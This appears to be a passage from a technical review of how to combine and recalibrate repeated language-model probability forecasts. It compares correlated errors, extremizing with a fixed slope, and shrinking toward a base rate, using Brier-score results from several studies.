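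On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, error correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, making ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. Correlation did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Errors were sometimes less correlated on a harder test set, but the ceiling on the effective number was never above 3.13.

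In a simulation in the same paper, taking the majority of ten independent ratings raised accuracy from 86% to nearly 100%. When the ratings had a correlation of 0.90, the majority of ten was no more accurate than a single rating.

### Measurements across different models

Averaging across different models may cancel little error, because their errors are correlated too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually reported for people. Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise". By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent models, and adding more such models could never raise that above 1.3.

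This overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters always answered close to 50%, their errors would have a correlation near 1 even if their small departures from 50% were unrelated. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a two-headed coin, each forecaster saw a separate flip, so their evidence was conditionally independent, but their errors still have a correlation of 2/3. Forecasts with highly correlated errors may therefore still need extremizing. The figures for people may also not be comparable if they come from other kinds of estimates. All three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging the models does not remove that bias.

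*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Newer models may therefore offer less variety than their number suggests.

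*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of the gap, but an equal vote also counts weaker models' answers as much as the best model's.

The table sets the measured correlations side by side. They describe different quantities, so the rows do not rank methods of sampling.

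| Source | What the correlation compares | Correlation | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Repeated scores from one model | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Zhang and Martinez | Repeated verdicts from one model, balanced test set | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Bay and Yearick | Correctness of repeated attempts, across problems | 0.41–0.61 | 1.6–2.5 |
| Spiro | Forecast errors of three different models | 0.77 | 1.3 |

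In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine different models classified the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Aitchison and colleagues, at the forecasting company Mantic, compared using one model with using several by testing how best to divide five samples among five models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and gave each model the results of research done in advance. The best division was two samples from a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

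Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own but contributed most to the group's score. Removing it lowered that score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two gave similar forecasts and could largely replace each other.

Aitchison and colleagues conclude that taking every sample from the strongest model is the wrong choice. Their experiment did not quite test this, because they drew only three samples per model and allowed no more than three in a group. They also chose the best division using the same questions they scored it on, and reported no confidence intervals. Still, the results suggest that a sample from a fairly accurate model with different errors helps more than another sample from a model already in the group.

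*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources of variety by having three models estimate people's weights, the masses of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. For the first two tasks, each model answered 15 times at each of five temperatures. Mixing temperatures gave no significant benefit over asking each model once at temperature 0. Taking the median across the three models helped, and at temperature 0 it was closer to the truth than 68% of individual estimates. For one photograph, two models guessed the person's weight too low and the third too high, so the median was closer to the truth than any model's typical answer.

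The models were small or fairly old and had to reply with a number, without reasoning, which left little room for repeated answers to differ. Even so, one result fits the distinction between samples and evidence well. When Talebirad and colleagues added the product's title to its photograph, the average error in the price estimates fell from 88% to 45%. The title identified the product, which repeated guesses from the photograph could not reliably do, however many were taken.

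### People who answer more than once

In *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) studied a similar problem in people. They compared averages across people with averages of one person's repeated estimates. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* describes the kind of task involved, in which a person chooses the more likely of two statements, such as two claims about which city has more people, and gives a confidence between 0.50 and 1.

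Ariely and colleagues predicted that the average of conditionally independent estimates should be highly diagnostic, meaning that it separates true statements from false ones well. If the estimates differ only by random error, they predicted that the average may already be well calibrated. The second case is the signal-plus-noise model with *a* equal to 1. Their two studies supported these predictions and examined how far they hold under less ideal conditions. Averaging the estimates of two to six judges was enough for a substantial improvement.

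The second prediction is qualified with "may" because it depends on whether the model is overconfident. Averaging one person's estimates recovers that person's underlying opinion, including any overconfidence in it, and the same is true of a model.

The bias–information–noise model, which Satopää and colleagues used to compare ways of combining forecasts, makes the parallel more precise. In this model an event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, Z*, is positive. A forecaster relies on another sum, Z, which includes only some of the relevant signals and may include irrelevant ones. The three components are:

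- bias, the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*
- information, the covariance of Z with Z*
- noise, the variance of Z minus that covariance

The forecaster then gives the probability that would be right if Z had no bias or noise. Repeated samples from one prompt have the same bias and, apart from facts that the model retrieves in only some runs, the same information, so averaging them can reduce only the noise. Noise can make a forecast too extreme or too moderate, depending on whether the irrelevant signals tend to reinforce or oppose the relevant ones.

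Satopää and colleagues applied the model to four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. For forecasts from untrained people 30 days before the outcome, averaging probabilities reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07. It also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, partly because the bounded scale pulled averages toward 50%. Larger crowds did not correct this pull, but averaging probits instead of probabilities nearly eliminated it.

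They also tested a Bayesian method that extremizes more as a crowd grows, on the assumption that more people have more information. It worked best overall, and especially well for large crowds of untrained people working alone. But when nearly all the people in a ten-person crowd were on the same team, it did worse than the plain average of probits. Team members had already shared what they knew, so most of their remaining disagreement was noise, and the method wrongly treated some of it as private information.

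Repeated samples from one prompt are more like that team than like people working alone, so a correction that grows with crowd size is risky for them too. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, for instance, rises by about 26% from two forecasters to ten. In the signal-plus-noise model, the increase from two samples to ten is less than 2% for samples as repeatable as those of Graham and colleagues.

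## The case for extremizing one model's forecasts

If a model's probabilities tend to be too close to 50%, its average forecast needs extremizing even when every run has the same evidence. Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater make this argument for their system, the AIA Forecaster.

### The argument from hedging

The simplest model of hedging multiplies the log odds that the evidence warrants by a number h below 1:

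stated log odds = h × warranted log odds

Averaging more runs does not change h, but multiplying the averaged log-odds by a slope of 1/h reverses the shrinkage. If h is 0.58, a model whose evidence warrants a probability of 0.81 answers 0.70, and a slope of √3 (about 1/0.58) restores 0.81. In the signal-plus-noise model, the slope approaches 1/h as the number of runs grows.

Alur and colleagues suspect that models hedge because of training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. They report that changing the prompt did little to prevent hedging, while correcting the finished forecast worked well. They fixed the correction's slope at √3 to avoid fitting it to their own benchmarks.

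### Ten agents and a supervisor

The AIA Forecaster starts with ten agents, each a separate run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Each agent chooses its own web searches, uses the results to decide what to search for next, and then writes a probability with its reasoning. The agents do not see each other's work.

A supervisor, also a language model, then reads the reasoning of all ten and lists points where they disagree, such as the right base rate. It runs new searches to settle them, gives a revised forecast, and rates its confidence in the revision as high, medium or low. The system uses the revision if the rating is high and the mean of the ten forecasts otherwise. Finally, it multiplies the log odds of the result by √3.

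On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the supervisor alone scored 0.1125, slightly better than the plain mean at 0.1140. The improvement seems to come from the new searches. A supervisor that combined the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, and one that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. Alur and colleagues found that models asked to combine forecasts give too much weight to outliers.

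The supervisor's advantage may not carry over to other questions. On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, the full system scored 0.1258, while a version without the supervisor scored 0.1242. In preliminary tests on other ForecastBench questions, Murphy found that a similar supervisor did worse than the mean.

### What the correction added

The table gives Brier scores on the 498 questions. "Same benchmark" means each question's correction was fitted to the other questions. The older benchmark was released with *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead of a slope.

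| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean of log odds, slope √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling, slope √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the older benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the older benchmark | 0.1134 |

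The slope may not account for all of the improvement to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues describe 0.1076 as the score of the corrected mean, but they report the same score for the full system, which includes the supervisor. The slope improved the score by 0.0049 if the supervisor contributed and by 0.0064 if it didn't. Extremizing the mean of log odds avoids this problem because it uses only the ten forecasts, without a supervisor. It beat the plain mean by 0.0055, although some of that gain may come from averaging log odds instead of probabilities. By any of these figures, the correction helped slightly more than averaging ten runs did, and applying it takes almost no computation.

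The fixed slope also did better than the one fitted on the older benchmark, which supports the decision not to fit a slope. Fitting it on the same benchmark gained only another 0.0005.

The plain mean of ten runs scored worse than the median of about eight superforecasters per question, which scored 0.1110. The corrected system scored better than that median, though the difference is not statistically significant. Extremizing also improves the superforecasters' median. The best slope in hindsight was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for the superforecasters, and the system with a slope of √3 still scored better than the superforecasters with a slope of 1.72.

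The superforecasters' slope of 1.72 weakens the link between hedging and training on human feedback, because superforecasters have had no such training. Their slope may be that high because they held separate evidence, or because these particular questions rewarded confident forecasts. If the same cause also affected the system, the model's own hedging would account for a slope of only about 1.3 (2.27 divided by 1.72).

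The questions seem to favor a slope anchored at 50%. Only 76 of the 498 come from prediction markets, and the rest are about recorded data, such as share prices and sports records. Murphy lists base rates for ForecastBench questions of this kind. Swimming world records survive 99% of the time, so moving a cautious forecast further from 50% helps. Share prices rise in 58% of cases, and a slope barely moves a forecast that close to 50%. On other questions, though, the same slope of √3 worsened the forecasts of Yuan and colleagues, and Li and colleagues fitted slopes well below 1.

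### Where the gains arise

The largest improvements came from forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, followed by those between 0.2 and 0.4. This is partly because a slope of √3 moves forecasts most near the middle of each half of the scale. It raises 0.75 by 0.12, but 0.52 by only 0.015 and 0.97 by only 0.03.

The improvement between 0.6 and 0.8 is still the best evidence for extremizing in the study, because extremizing raises forecasts above 50% while shrinking lowers them. If the correction helped forecasts around 0.70, more than about three quarters of those events must have happened, so shrinking the forecasts would have made them worse.

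Extremizing forecasts that are already near 0 or 1 improves the Brier score little and can make other scores much worse. Raising 0.95 to 0.994 can improve the Brier score by at most 0.0025. Under a logarithmic score, the same change raises the penalty from 3.0 to 5.1 if the event doesn't happen. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that 38% of the winning bots in a fall 2025 tournament capped their forecasts at a maximum and minimum. Among the winners, bots that did this tended to score higher. A user can extremize forecasts in the middle of the scale and cap those at the ends.

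The synthesis also reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier score of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and cites the AIA Forecaster as support. But it does not report whether the slope was above 1, so the improvement is not evidence that the bots hedged.

### Two examples of hedging

Alur and colleagues illustrate hedging with two excerpts from o3's reasoning. In one, the model forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would gain value over the next month. The model's reasoning included a base rate, that such indices rise in about 61% of months. Its forecast started at 0.62 and ended at 0.60 after it considered several risks. The index rose, but 0.60 is close to the base rate, and one outcome cannot show that it was too low. A slope of √3 would raise the forecast to 0.67, which helps only if more than about 63% of such forecasts come true.

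The other question asked whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model calculated a more than 99% chance that it would survive any given week. The model then hedged, lowering its forecast from 0.98 to 0.97 to allow for unlikely events. The record survived, so the hedging worsened the Brier score, but only by 0.0005, and the Paris Olympics, where the record could have been broken, fell within that month. Neither case comes close to answering 0.60 when 0.85 would be right, an error that would take a slope of 4.3 to correct.

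A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why it chose a number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied open models trained for forecasting. When they made a model answer before reasoning, they recovered most of its final answers and confidence. When they removed a source that strongly influenced a forecast, the written reasoning stayed the same in 23% of cases. If o3 behaves similarly, it may have been heading for 0.97 before it wrote about unlikely events.

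### Does training on human feedback cause hedging?

The suggestion appeared before the AIA Forecaster, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. That paper describes a GPT-4 system that rarely gave low probabilities, even when a human crowd was nearly certain, and attributes this to safety training. Yet the system was well calibrated, with only slight underconfidence near 0 and 1, and standard recalibration methods did not improve its score. A forecaster who knows less than the crowd should stay closer to 50%, so a model can be less extreme than a crowd without hedging.

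More recent studies do not find that models generally hedge, even in the case of o3. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sports, and o3 had the lowest calibration error. It often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and these forecasts were almost always right. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were overconfident, especially about events they considered likely, while o3 was close to calibrated when asked directly. These results are hard to reconcile with a best slope of 2.27, unless the hedging depends on the questions or on how the agents do their research.

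The prompt can greatly affect how much a model hedges. In the same study, when a fictional narrative framed the questions, two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Multiplying the log odds by a constant can't correct this extreme hedging, because the log odds of 50% are 0.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts averaged over seven model versions. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models whether cancer trials would be completed. A DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate. The other models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%, while 75% of the trials were completed. This looks like mild hedging, but general pessimism about trials would produce the same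 pattern.

Comparing a model before and after the later stages of training, which include human feedback, tests the proposed cause directly. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) did this for eleven pairs of models in *OptimismBench*. They asked separately for the probability that something would succeed and that it would fail, and measured how far the two answers leaned toward success. Later training reduced the lean in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 percentage points, and increased it in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points.

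Their measure captures optimism, not hedging, since a model that always answers 50% would score as perfectly neutral. But it shows that later training can shift stated probabilities in opposite directions in different model families, which makes one universal effect on hedging less likely. When a scenario included the probability, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", the models repeated it accurately, so any hedging must arise when a model has to estimate a probability itself.

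On questions with a definite answer, researchers usually report that later training makes models overconfident instead. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that models are well calibrated before this training and less so after it. Sarfati and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast was overconfident at every temperature they tried. A reward that only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one.

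Underconfidence also occurs without training on human feedback. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices for political events on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. So a fitted slope above 1 doesn't show what caused the underconfidence. A better test would be to fit slopes to the same model's forecasts before and after training on human feedback, using the same questions and evidence.

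### Hedging and separate searches

The success of √3 does not show why the ten agents' average was too cautious. The agents searched separately, so each may have found facts the others missed, which would make their average too cautious. But the same slope would also work if they all had the same evidence and hedged by the same amount.

The published scores suggest that separate evidence played a small part. The small gain from averaging implies that the runs usually gave similar forecasts, with a variance of about 0.005 on the same question. If each run was calibrated on the evidence it had, the correction for separate evidence would be n / (1 + (n − 1)c), where c is the correlation between two runs' forecasts. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score is lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate, and the difference is exactly the variance of its forecasts across questions.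 For a single run, that variance was about 0.09 to 0.13 if between 30% and 70% of the questions resolved Yes.

These figures make c at least 0.95 and the correction at most about 1.05. An average of 0.70 should therefore rise to 0.71 or 0.72, whereas a slope of √3 would raise it to 0.81. Hedging could not conceal much larger disagreements between runs, because it shrinks the differences between runs and between questions by the same proportion. This is a rough estimate from summary scores, but if the system does need a slope of √3 or more, most of the reason must lie in the individual runs.

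The estimate is also an average over all questions. On a few questions, one agent may have found something decisive that the others missed, and the supervisor can then check its claim.

Fitting the slope to single runs would test this without new forecasts, because the system already records ten per question. If hedging fully explains the best slope of 2.27, the best slope for single runs should be slightly above 2, since averaging removed so little noise. If separate evidence fully explains it, the single-run slope should be about 1, and the slope should rise as more runs are averaged. A single-run slope of 1.5 would suggest that both contribute. With 498 questions and forecasts about as spread out as in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 0.2 or less, small enough to distinguish 1 from 2. The fit should include an intercept, because otherwise a general tendency to overestimate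 the chance of Yes can look like hedging.

Leaked information could also raise the single-run slope. Alur and colleagues tested their system on past events and estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the forecast date. An agent that reads such a hint and still answers cautiously will look underconfident. When they replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 0.50, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This check measured the effect on accuracy, and a few leaks could affect the slope differently. Refitting the slope without the suspicious questions, or on events that had not yet happened when the agents ran, would show whether leaks raised it.

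## The case for shrinking one model's forecasts

Averaging samples from one model doesn't remove the overconfidence they share. If a model tends to give an 80% probability to events that happen 60% of the time, its average forecast needs shrinking toward 50%, no matter how many samples are averaged.

The equation for hedging also covers overconfidence, with h above 1. If h is 2, a model whose evidence warrants 0.67 answers 0.80, and a slope of 0.5 restores 0.67. Models' forecasts may also be too high on average, which a slope anchored at 50% cannot correct. When most events do not happen, moving high forecasts toward the base rate reduces both errors. The base rate is a sensible target because it is the best forecast without evidence about the particular question, and an overconfident model gives too much weight to its evidence.

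### A test with fixed documents

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University make this case with InfoDelphi, a system whose agents read partly different documents and exchange arguments before forecasting. They also applied InfoDelphi's correction to nine other methods, including plain averages of repeated samples.

All the methods used gpt-5.4-mini to answer two sets of yes-or-no questions. The first set has 250 questions from Polymarket that resolved between September and December 2025, 106 of them about sports. The second has 231 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark, that resolved between January and June 2026. For each question, Li and colleagues collected up to 20 documents from before the resolution date, removed any that seemed to reveal the outcome, and used the same collection for every method. Repeated samples of one prompt could therefore differ only because of the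 model's randomness.

The correction, called the distance rule, moves each average toward 0.30. It halves the distance for averages above 0.30 and reduces it by one fifth for averages below. The corrected forecast therefore always lies between 0.06 and 0.65, and it favors Yes only if the original average exceeds 0.70.

Li and colleagues chose these three numbers by comparing forecasts with outcomes on the Polymarket questions, then applied them unchanged to FutureX, so only the FutureX scores are a test on new questions. As a check, they chose among several settings using four fifths of the Polymarket questions and scored the choice on the remaining fifth. The result was at least as good, but the settings were all variations on the rule they had already chosen using the full set.

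The rule adjusts high forecasts more than low ones because the model was overconfident mostly when it leaned toward Yes. One question asked whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" during a television appearance. Two agents gave 0.68 and 0.72, partly because she had used the word in a recent interview. A third gave 0.22, reasoning that any particular word is unlikely to come up in a short live broadcast. She did not say it. The three forecasts average 0.54, which the rule lowers to 0.42.

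### The effect on repeated samples

The table gives Brier scores before and after the correction. The AIA version has ten agents and a supervisor, as in the original system, but uses the fixed documents instead of separate searches and leaves out the √3 step.

| Method | Polymarket, before | Polymarket, after | FutureX, before | FutureX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.2063 | 0.1738 | 0.2611 | 0.2158 |
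| Mean of five runs | 0.1965 | 0.1706 | 0.2713 | 0.2218 |
| Median of five agents | 0.1992 | 0.1701 | 0.2888 | 0.2309 |
| AIA version | 0.1897 | 0.1651 | 0.2764 | 0.2223 |
| InfoDelphi | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.2212 | 0.2006 |

On the Polymarket questions, averaging five runs instead of using one improved the score by 0.0098, and shrinking the average improved it by another 0.0259. On FutureX, the five-run average scored worse than the single run. Averaging cannot cause that, so those five runs must have been less accurate than the single one, perhaps by chance. Shrinking still improved their average's score by 0.0495. In both sets, the samples shared most of the error that a user could remove without new evidence.

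These gains look less impressive beside a constant forecast. Always answering with the base rate would score 0.1782 on the Polymarket questions and 0.2290 on FutureX, and before correction none of the nine comparison methods beat that on either set. Nobody knows the exact base rate in advance, but a constant forecast of 0.30 would score 0.183 and 0.232, which also beats the uncorrected five-run average. Shrinking that average improved its score, but about 70% of the improvement on Polymarket and 85% on FutureX only brought it level with the base rate. The corrected average beat the base rate by less than 0.008 on each set.

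### Why weak forecasts need heavy shrinking

A forecaster who loses to the base rate should usually keep less than half of each forecast's distance from it. To see why, suppose the forecasts average to the base rate b. Let V be their variance across questions and C their covariance with the outcomes. If a user keeps a fraction w of each forecast's distance from b, the expected Brier score is

b(1 − b) − 2wC + w²V

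This is lowest when w = C/V. Setting w to 0 gives the constant forecast, and setting it to 1 gives the uncorrected forecasts, which score worse than the constant if C/V is below one half.

Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster gives 0.80 to half of the questions and 0.20 to the rest. If the events given 0.80 happen 65% of the time and those given 0.20 happen 35% of the time, the forecaster scores 0.25, the same as someone who always answers 0.50. The best w is then 0.5. If the frequencies are instead 60% and 40%, the forecaster scores 0.28, the best w is one third, and shrinking lowers the score to 0.24. In both cases the forecasts contain some information, but the forecaster overstates it.

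The model's forecasts may also be too high on average, which could partly explain why they score worse than the base rate. With this bias removed, the best w may be above one half. Shrinking forecasts toward 0.30, with a stronger pull on those above it, reduces both faults at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement comes from correcting each.

The best w also equals the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, multiplied by the outcomes' standard deviation and divided by the forecasts' standard deviation. On the Polymarket questions, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.42. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore be calibrated if the forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.13. If their standard deviation were 0.30, the forecaster should keep only 42% of each forecast's distance from the base rate. A weak forecaster's probabilities need shrinking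 when they are as spread out as a strong forecaster's, but not when they already stay close enough to the base rate.

Li and colleagues' results fit this account. They score how well each method ranks questions, using the probability that a randomly chosen Yes question gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen No question. Guessing scores 0.5, and shrinking does not change the score. On the Polymarket questions, the method that ranked worst scored 0.591, and shrinking improved its forecasts by 0.0498. InfoDelphi ranked best, at 0.757, and shrinking improved its forecasts by only 0.0072. On FutureX, too, the method that ranked worst gained the most from shrinking and the one that ranked best gained the least. A correction that suits gpt-5.4-mini may therefore be too strong for a model that forecasts better, or for the same model with better documents.

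### Why an asymmetric rule beat Platt scaling

Li and colleagues fitted Platt slopes to InfoDelphi's final forecasts and got 0.562 on the Polymarket questions and 0.379 on FutureX. The agents made these forecasts after exchanging arguments, so the forecasts are not independent samples. The five-run average ranked questions less well than InfoDelphi did, so its slope was probably even lower.

The agents already had instructions to start from a base rate and to move toward it when the evidence was indirect or out of date. Slopes this far below 1 suggest that the instructions did not remove the overconfidence.

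| Correction of InfoDelphi's forecasts | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the other set | 0.1632 | 0.2069 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same set | 0.1591 | 0.2033 |
| Distance rule, anchor 0.30 | 0.1575 | 0.2006 |

The distance rule did better than Platt scaling even on FutureX, where Platt scaling had been fitted to the same questions. The two corrections change low forecasts by almost the same amount. Platt scaling fitted to Polymarket raises 0.10 to 0.15, and the distance rule raises it to 0.14. They differ much more on high forecasts, where Platt scaling lowers 0.95 to 0.76 and the distance rule lowers it to 0.63.

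Platt scaling uses one slope for the whole log-odds scale. If the model is badly overconfident about likely events and nearly calibrated elsewhere, a slope low enough to correct the high forecasts distorts the others. A slope and intercept that match the distance rule at both 0.10 and 0.95 would lower 0.50 to 0.31, while the distance rule gives 0.40.

But the improvement over Platt scaling is small, and the best asymmetric rule differs between the two question sets. On the Polymarket questions, leaving low forecasts alone lowers InfoDelphi's score further, to 0.1558. On FutureX, the score improves to 0.1996 if the rule keeps only 60% of a low forecast's distance from the anchor, and the Platt fit raises a forecast of 0.10 to 0.22. The model's low forecasts on FutureX therefore seem to be overconfident too.

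Li and colleagues argue that the weights of 0.5 and 0.8 describe the model and can stay fixed while the anchor follows the base rate. They tested this by reweighting the questions that resolved Yes to vary the base rate, estimating the anchor each time from 30 outcomes. The correction improved the score at every base rate from 10% to 90%, but the uncorrected forecasts are easy to beat when the base rate is high. At a base rate of 70%, the correction lowered the Polymarket score from 0.3087 to 0.2629, while a constant forecast of 0.70 would score 0.21. When most events happen, the worst errors come from forecasts that are too low, and the rule moves these only a fifth of the way to the anchor. Shrinking low forecasts less than high ones probably suits only questions that usually resolve No.

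### When calibrated forecasters need a less extreme aggregate

Shrinking an average can be right even if every forecaster is calibrated. Lichtendahl and colleagues study a model in which each forecaster sees some private observations and some that the whole group shares. The person combining the forecasts knows the base rate and how many observations of each kind there are, but sees only the forecasters' probabilities. The best aggregate, given by Bayes' theorem, is sometimes closer to the base rate than the average is.

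One of their examples is about loans. At first, every default rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the probability that the next borrower defaults is 0.50. After d defaults in n loans, that probability is (d + 1) / (n + 2). Suppose one forecaster has seen two loans that both defaulted and says 0.75, and another has seen one default and one repayment and says 0.50. Their average is 0.625.

If the two forecasters saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the best aggregate is 0.67, more extreme than the average. If they had one loan in common, that loan must have defaulted, because the first forecaster saw only defaults. Together they then saw two defaults in three loans, so the best aggregate is 0.60, less extreme than the average. The average gives too much weight to the default that both forecasters counted.

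If both had said 0.75, however, the best aggregate would still be more extreme than their average, at 0.83 without a shared loan and 0.80 with one. Shrinking is right only for some combinations of forecasts, and the theorem that averages of distinct calibrated forecasts are underconfident still holds over all questions together.

Forecasts often fall on opposite sides of the base rate. In another version of the model, the event happens if a normally distributed quantity is above zero, and the forecasters share no observations. With a base rate of 19%, forecasts of 36% and 11% average 23.5%, but the best aggregate is 21.9%, which is closer to the base rate. The average understates the evidence behind the lower forecast because the probability scale is compressed near 0.

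Lichtendahl and colleagues tested the approach by combining three machine-learning models' forecasts of mortgage defaults and of defects in used cars. Their best aggregate was less extreme than the plain average for about 20% of the loans and 19% of the cars. The gain in accuracy was small. On the loans, for example, the logarithmic score fell from 0.2347 to 0.2327 (lower is better). The aggregate also weighted the three models unequally, so some of the moves toward the base rate may come from giving the best model more weight.

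*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, reports a wider range. The best aggregate was less extreme than the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when the forecasts lay on both sides of the base rate. A user could easily check whether repeated samples do the same.

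But the theory does not justify halving a model's forecasts. For n similar forecasters, the weights on their forecasts again sum to n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is now the correlation of their evidence. As r approaches 1, the natural assumption for samples of one prompt, so does the sum, and the best aggregate becomes the plain average. A much lower weight is right only if the forecasts are miscalibrated, so the case for heavy shrinking depends on measurements of overconfidence. If forecasts are miscalibrated, Lichtendahl and colleagues would recalibrate each one before combining them.

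### Other measurements of overconfidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, 40% of which resolved Yes. The models were given each question and its description, but no news, and were instructed to be calibrated. The table groups the forecasts of Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated of the five.

| Forecast range | Mean forecast | Share that resolved Yes | Questions |
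|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 68 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 73 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 70 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 53 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 36 |

Fitting Platt scaling to Nel's more detailed version of this table gives a slope of about 0.48 (standard error 0.09) and an intercept of about −0.28. This correction leaves forecasts of 0.37 unchanged, and that value is again close to the base rate. Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly beat the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.241. Its forecasts would do best if they kept about 0.6 of their distance from the base rate.

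Nel's most dramatic result is less reliable. Among questions to which GPT-5.2 gave more than 90%, only 34% resolved Yes, an apparent gap of 62 percentage points. But the model gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, although it often answered No. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, which Nel treated as the probability of Yes. On that reading, the model was right about 72% of the time when its confidence averaged 96%, a gap of 24 points, which is still serious overconfidence.

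Like Li and colleagues, two other studies find the errors mainly on the high side. Sarfati and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model was nearly calibrated when it stated a confidence below 0.5, but it was right 70% of the time when it stated 0.93 and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. They also trained a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. It distinguished right from wrong answers no better than the stated confidence did, but its calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. This suggests that part of the model's overconfidence comes from how it converts internal information into a number, and that a correction can fix that part.

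*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but its accuracy fell sharply above that. Qwen-32B gave near-certain forecasts for events that happened half the time.

Stronger models with better information seem to need much less correction. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had average calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.043, while weaker models had errors of up to 0.2. The prompts included recent news and current market prices, and a model that stays close to good prices will be fairly well calibrated even if it would be poorly calibrated without them. But the market prices had a calibration error of 0.069, so the models were not simply copying them.

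In a test where the model had no market prices or base rates, Murphy used cross-validation to choose how far to shrink the average of five Gemini 3.1 Pro runs on 400 ForecastBench questions. The best setting was no shrinkage, which is evidence against a slope below 1 when shrinking toward 50%, the only anchor tested. It does not rule out a benefit from shrinking toward a base rate. The test also excluded slopes above 1, so it could not have detected hedging.

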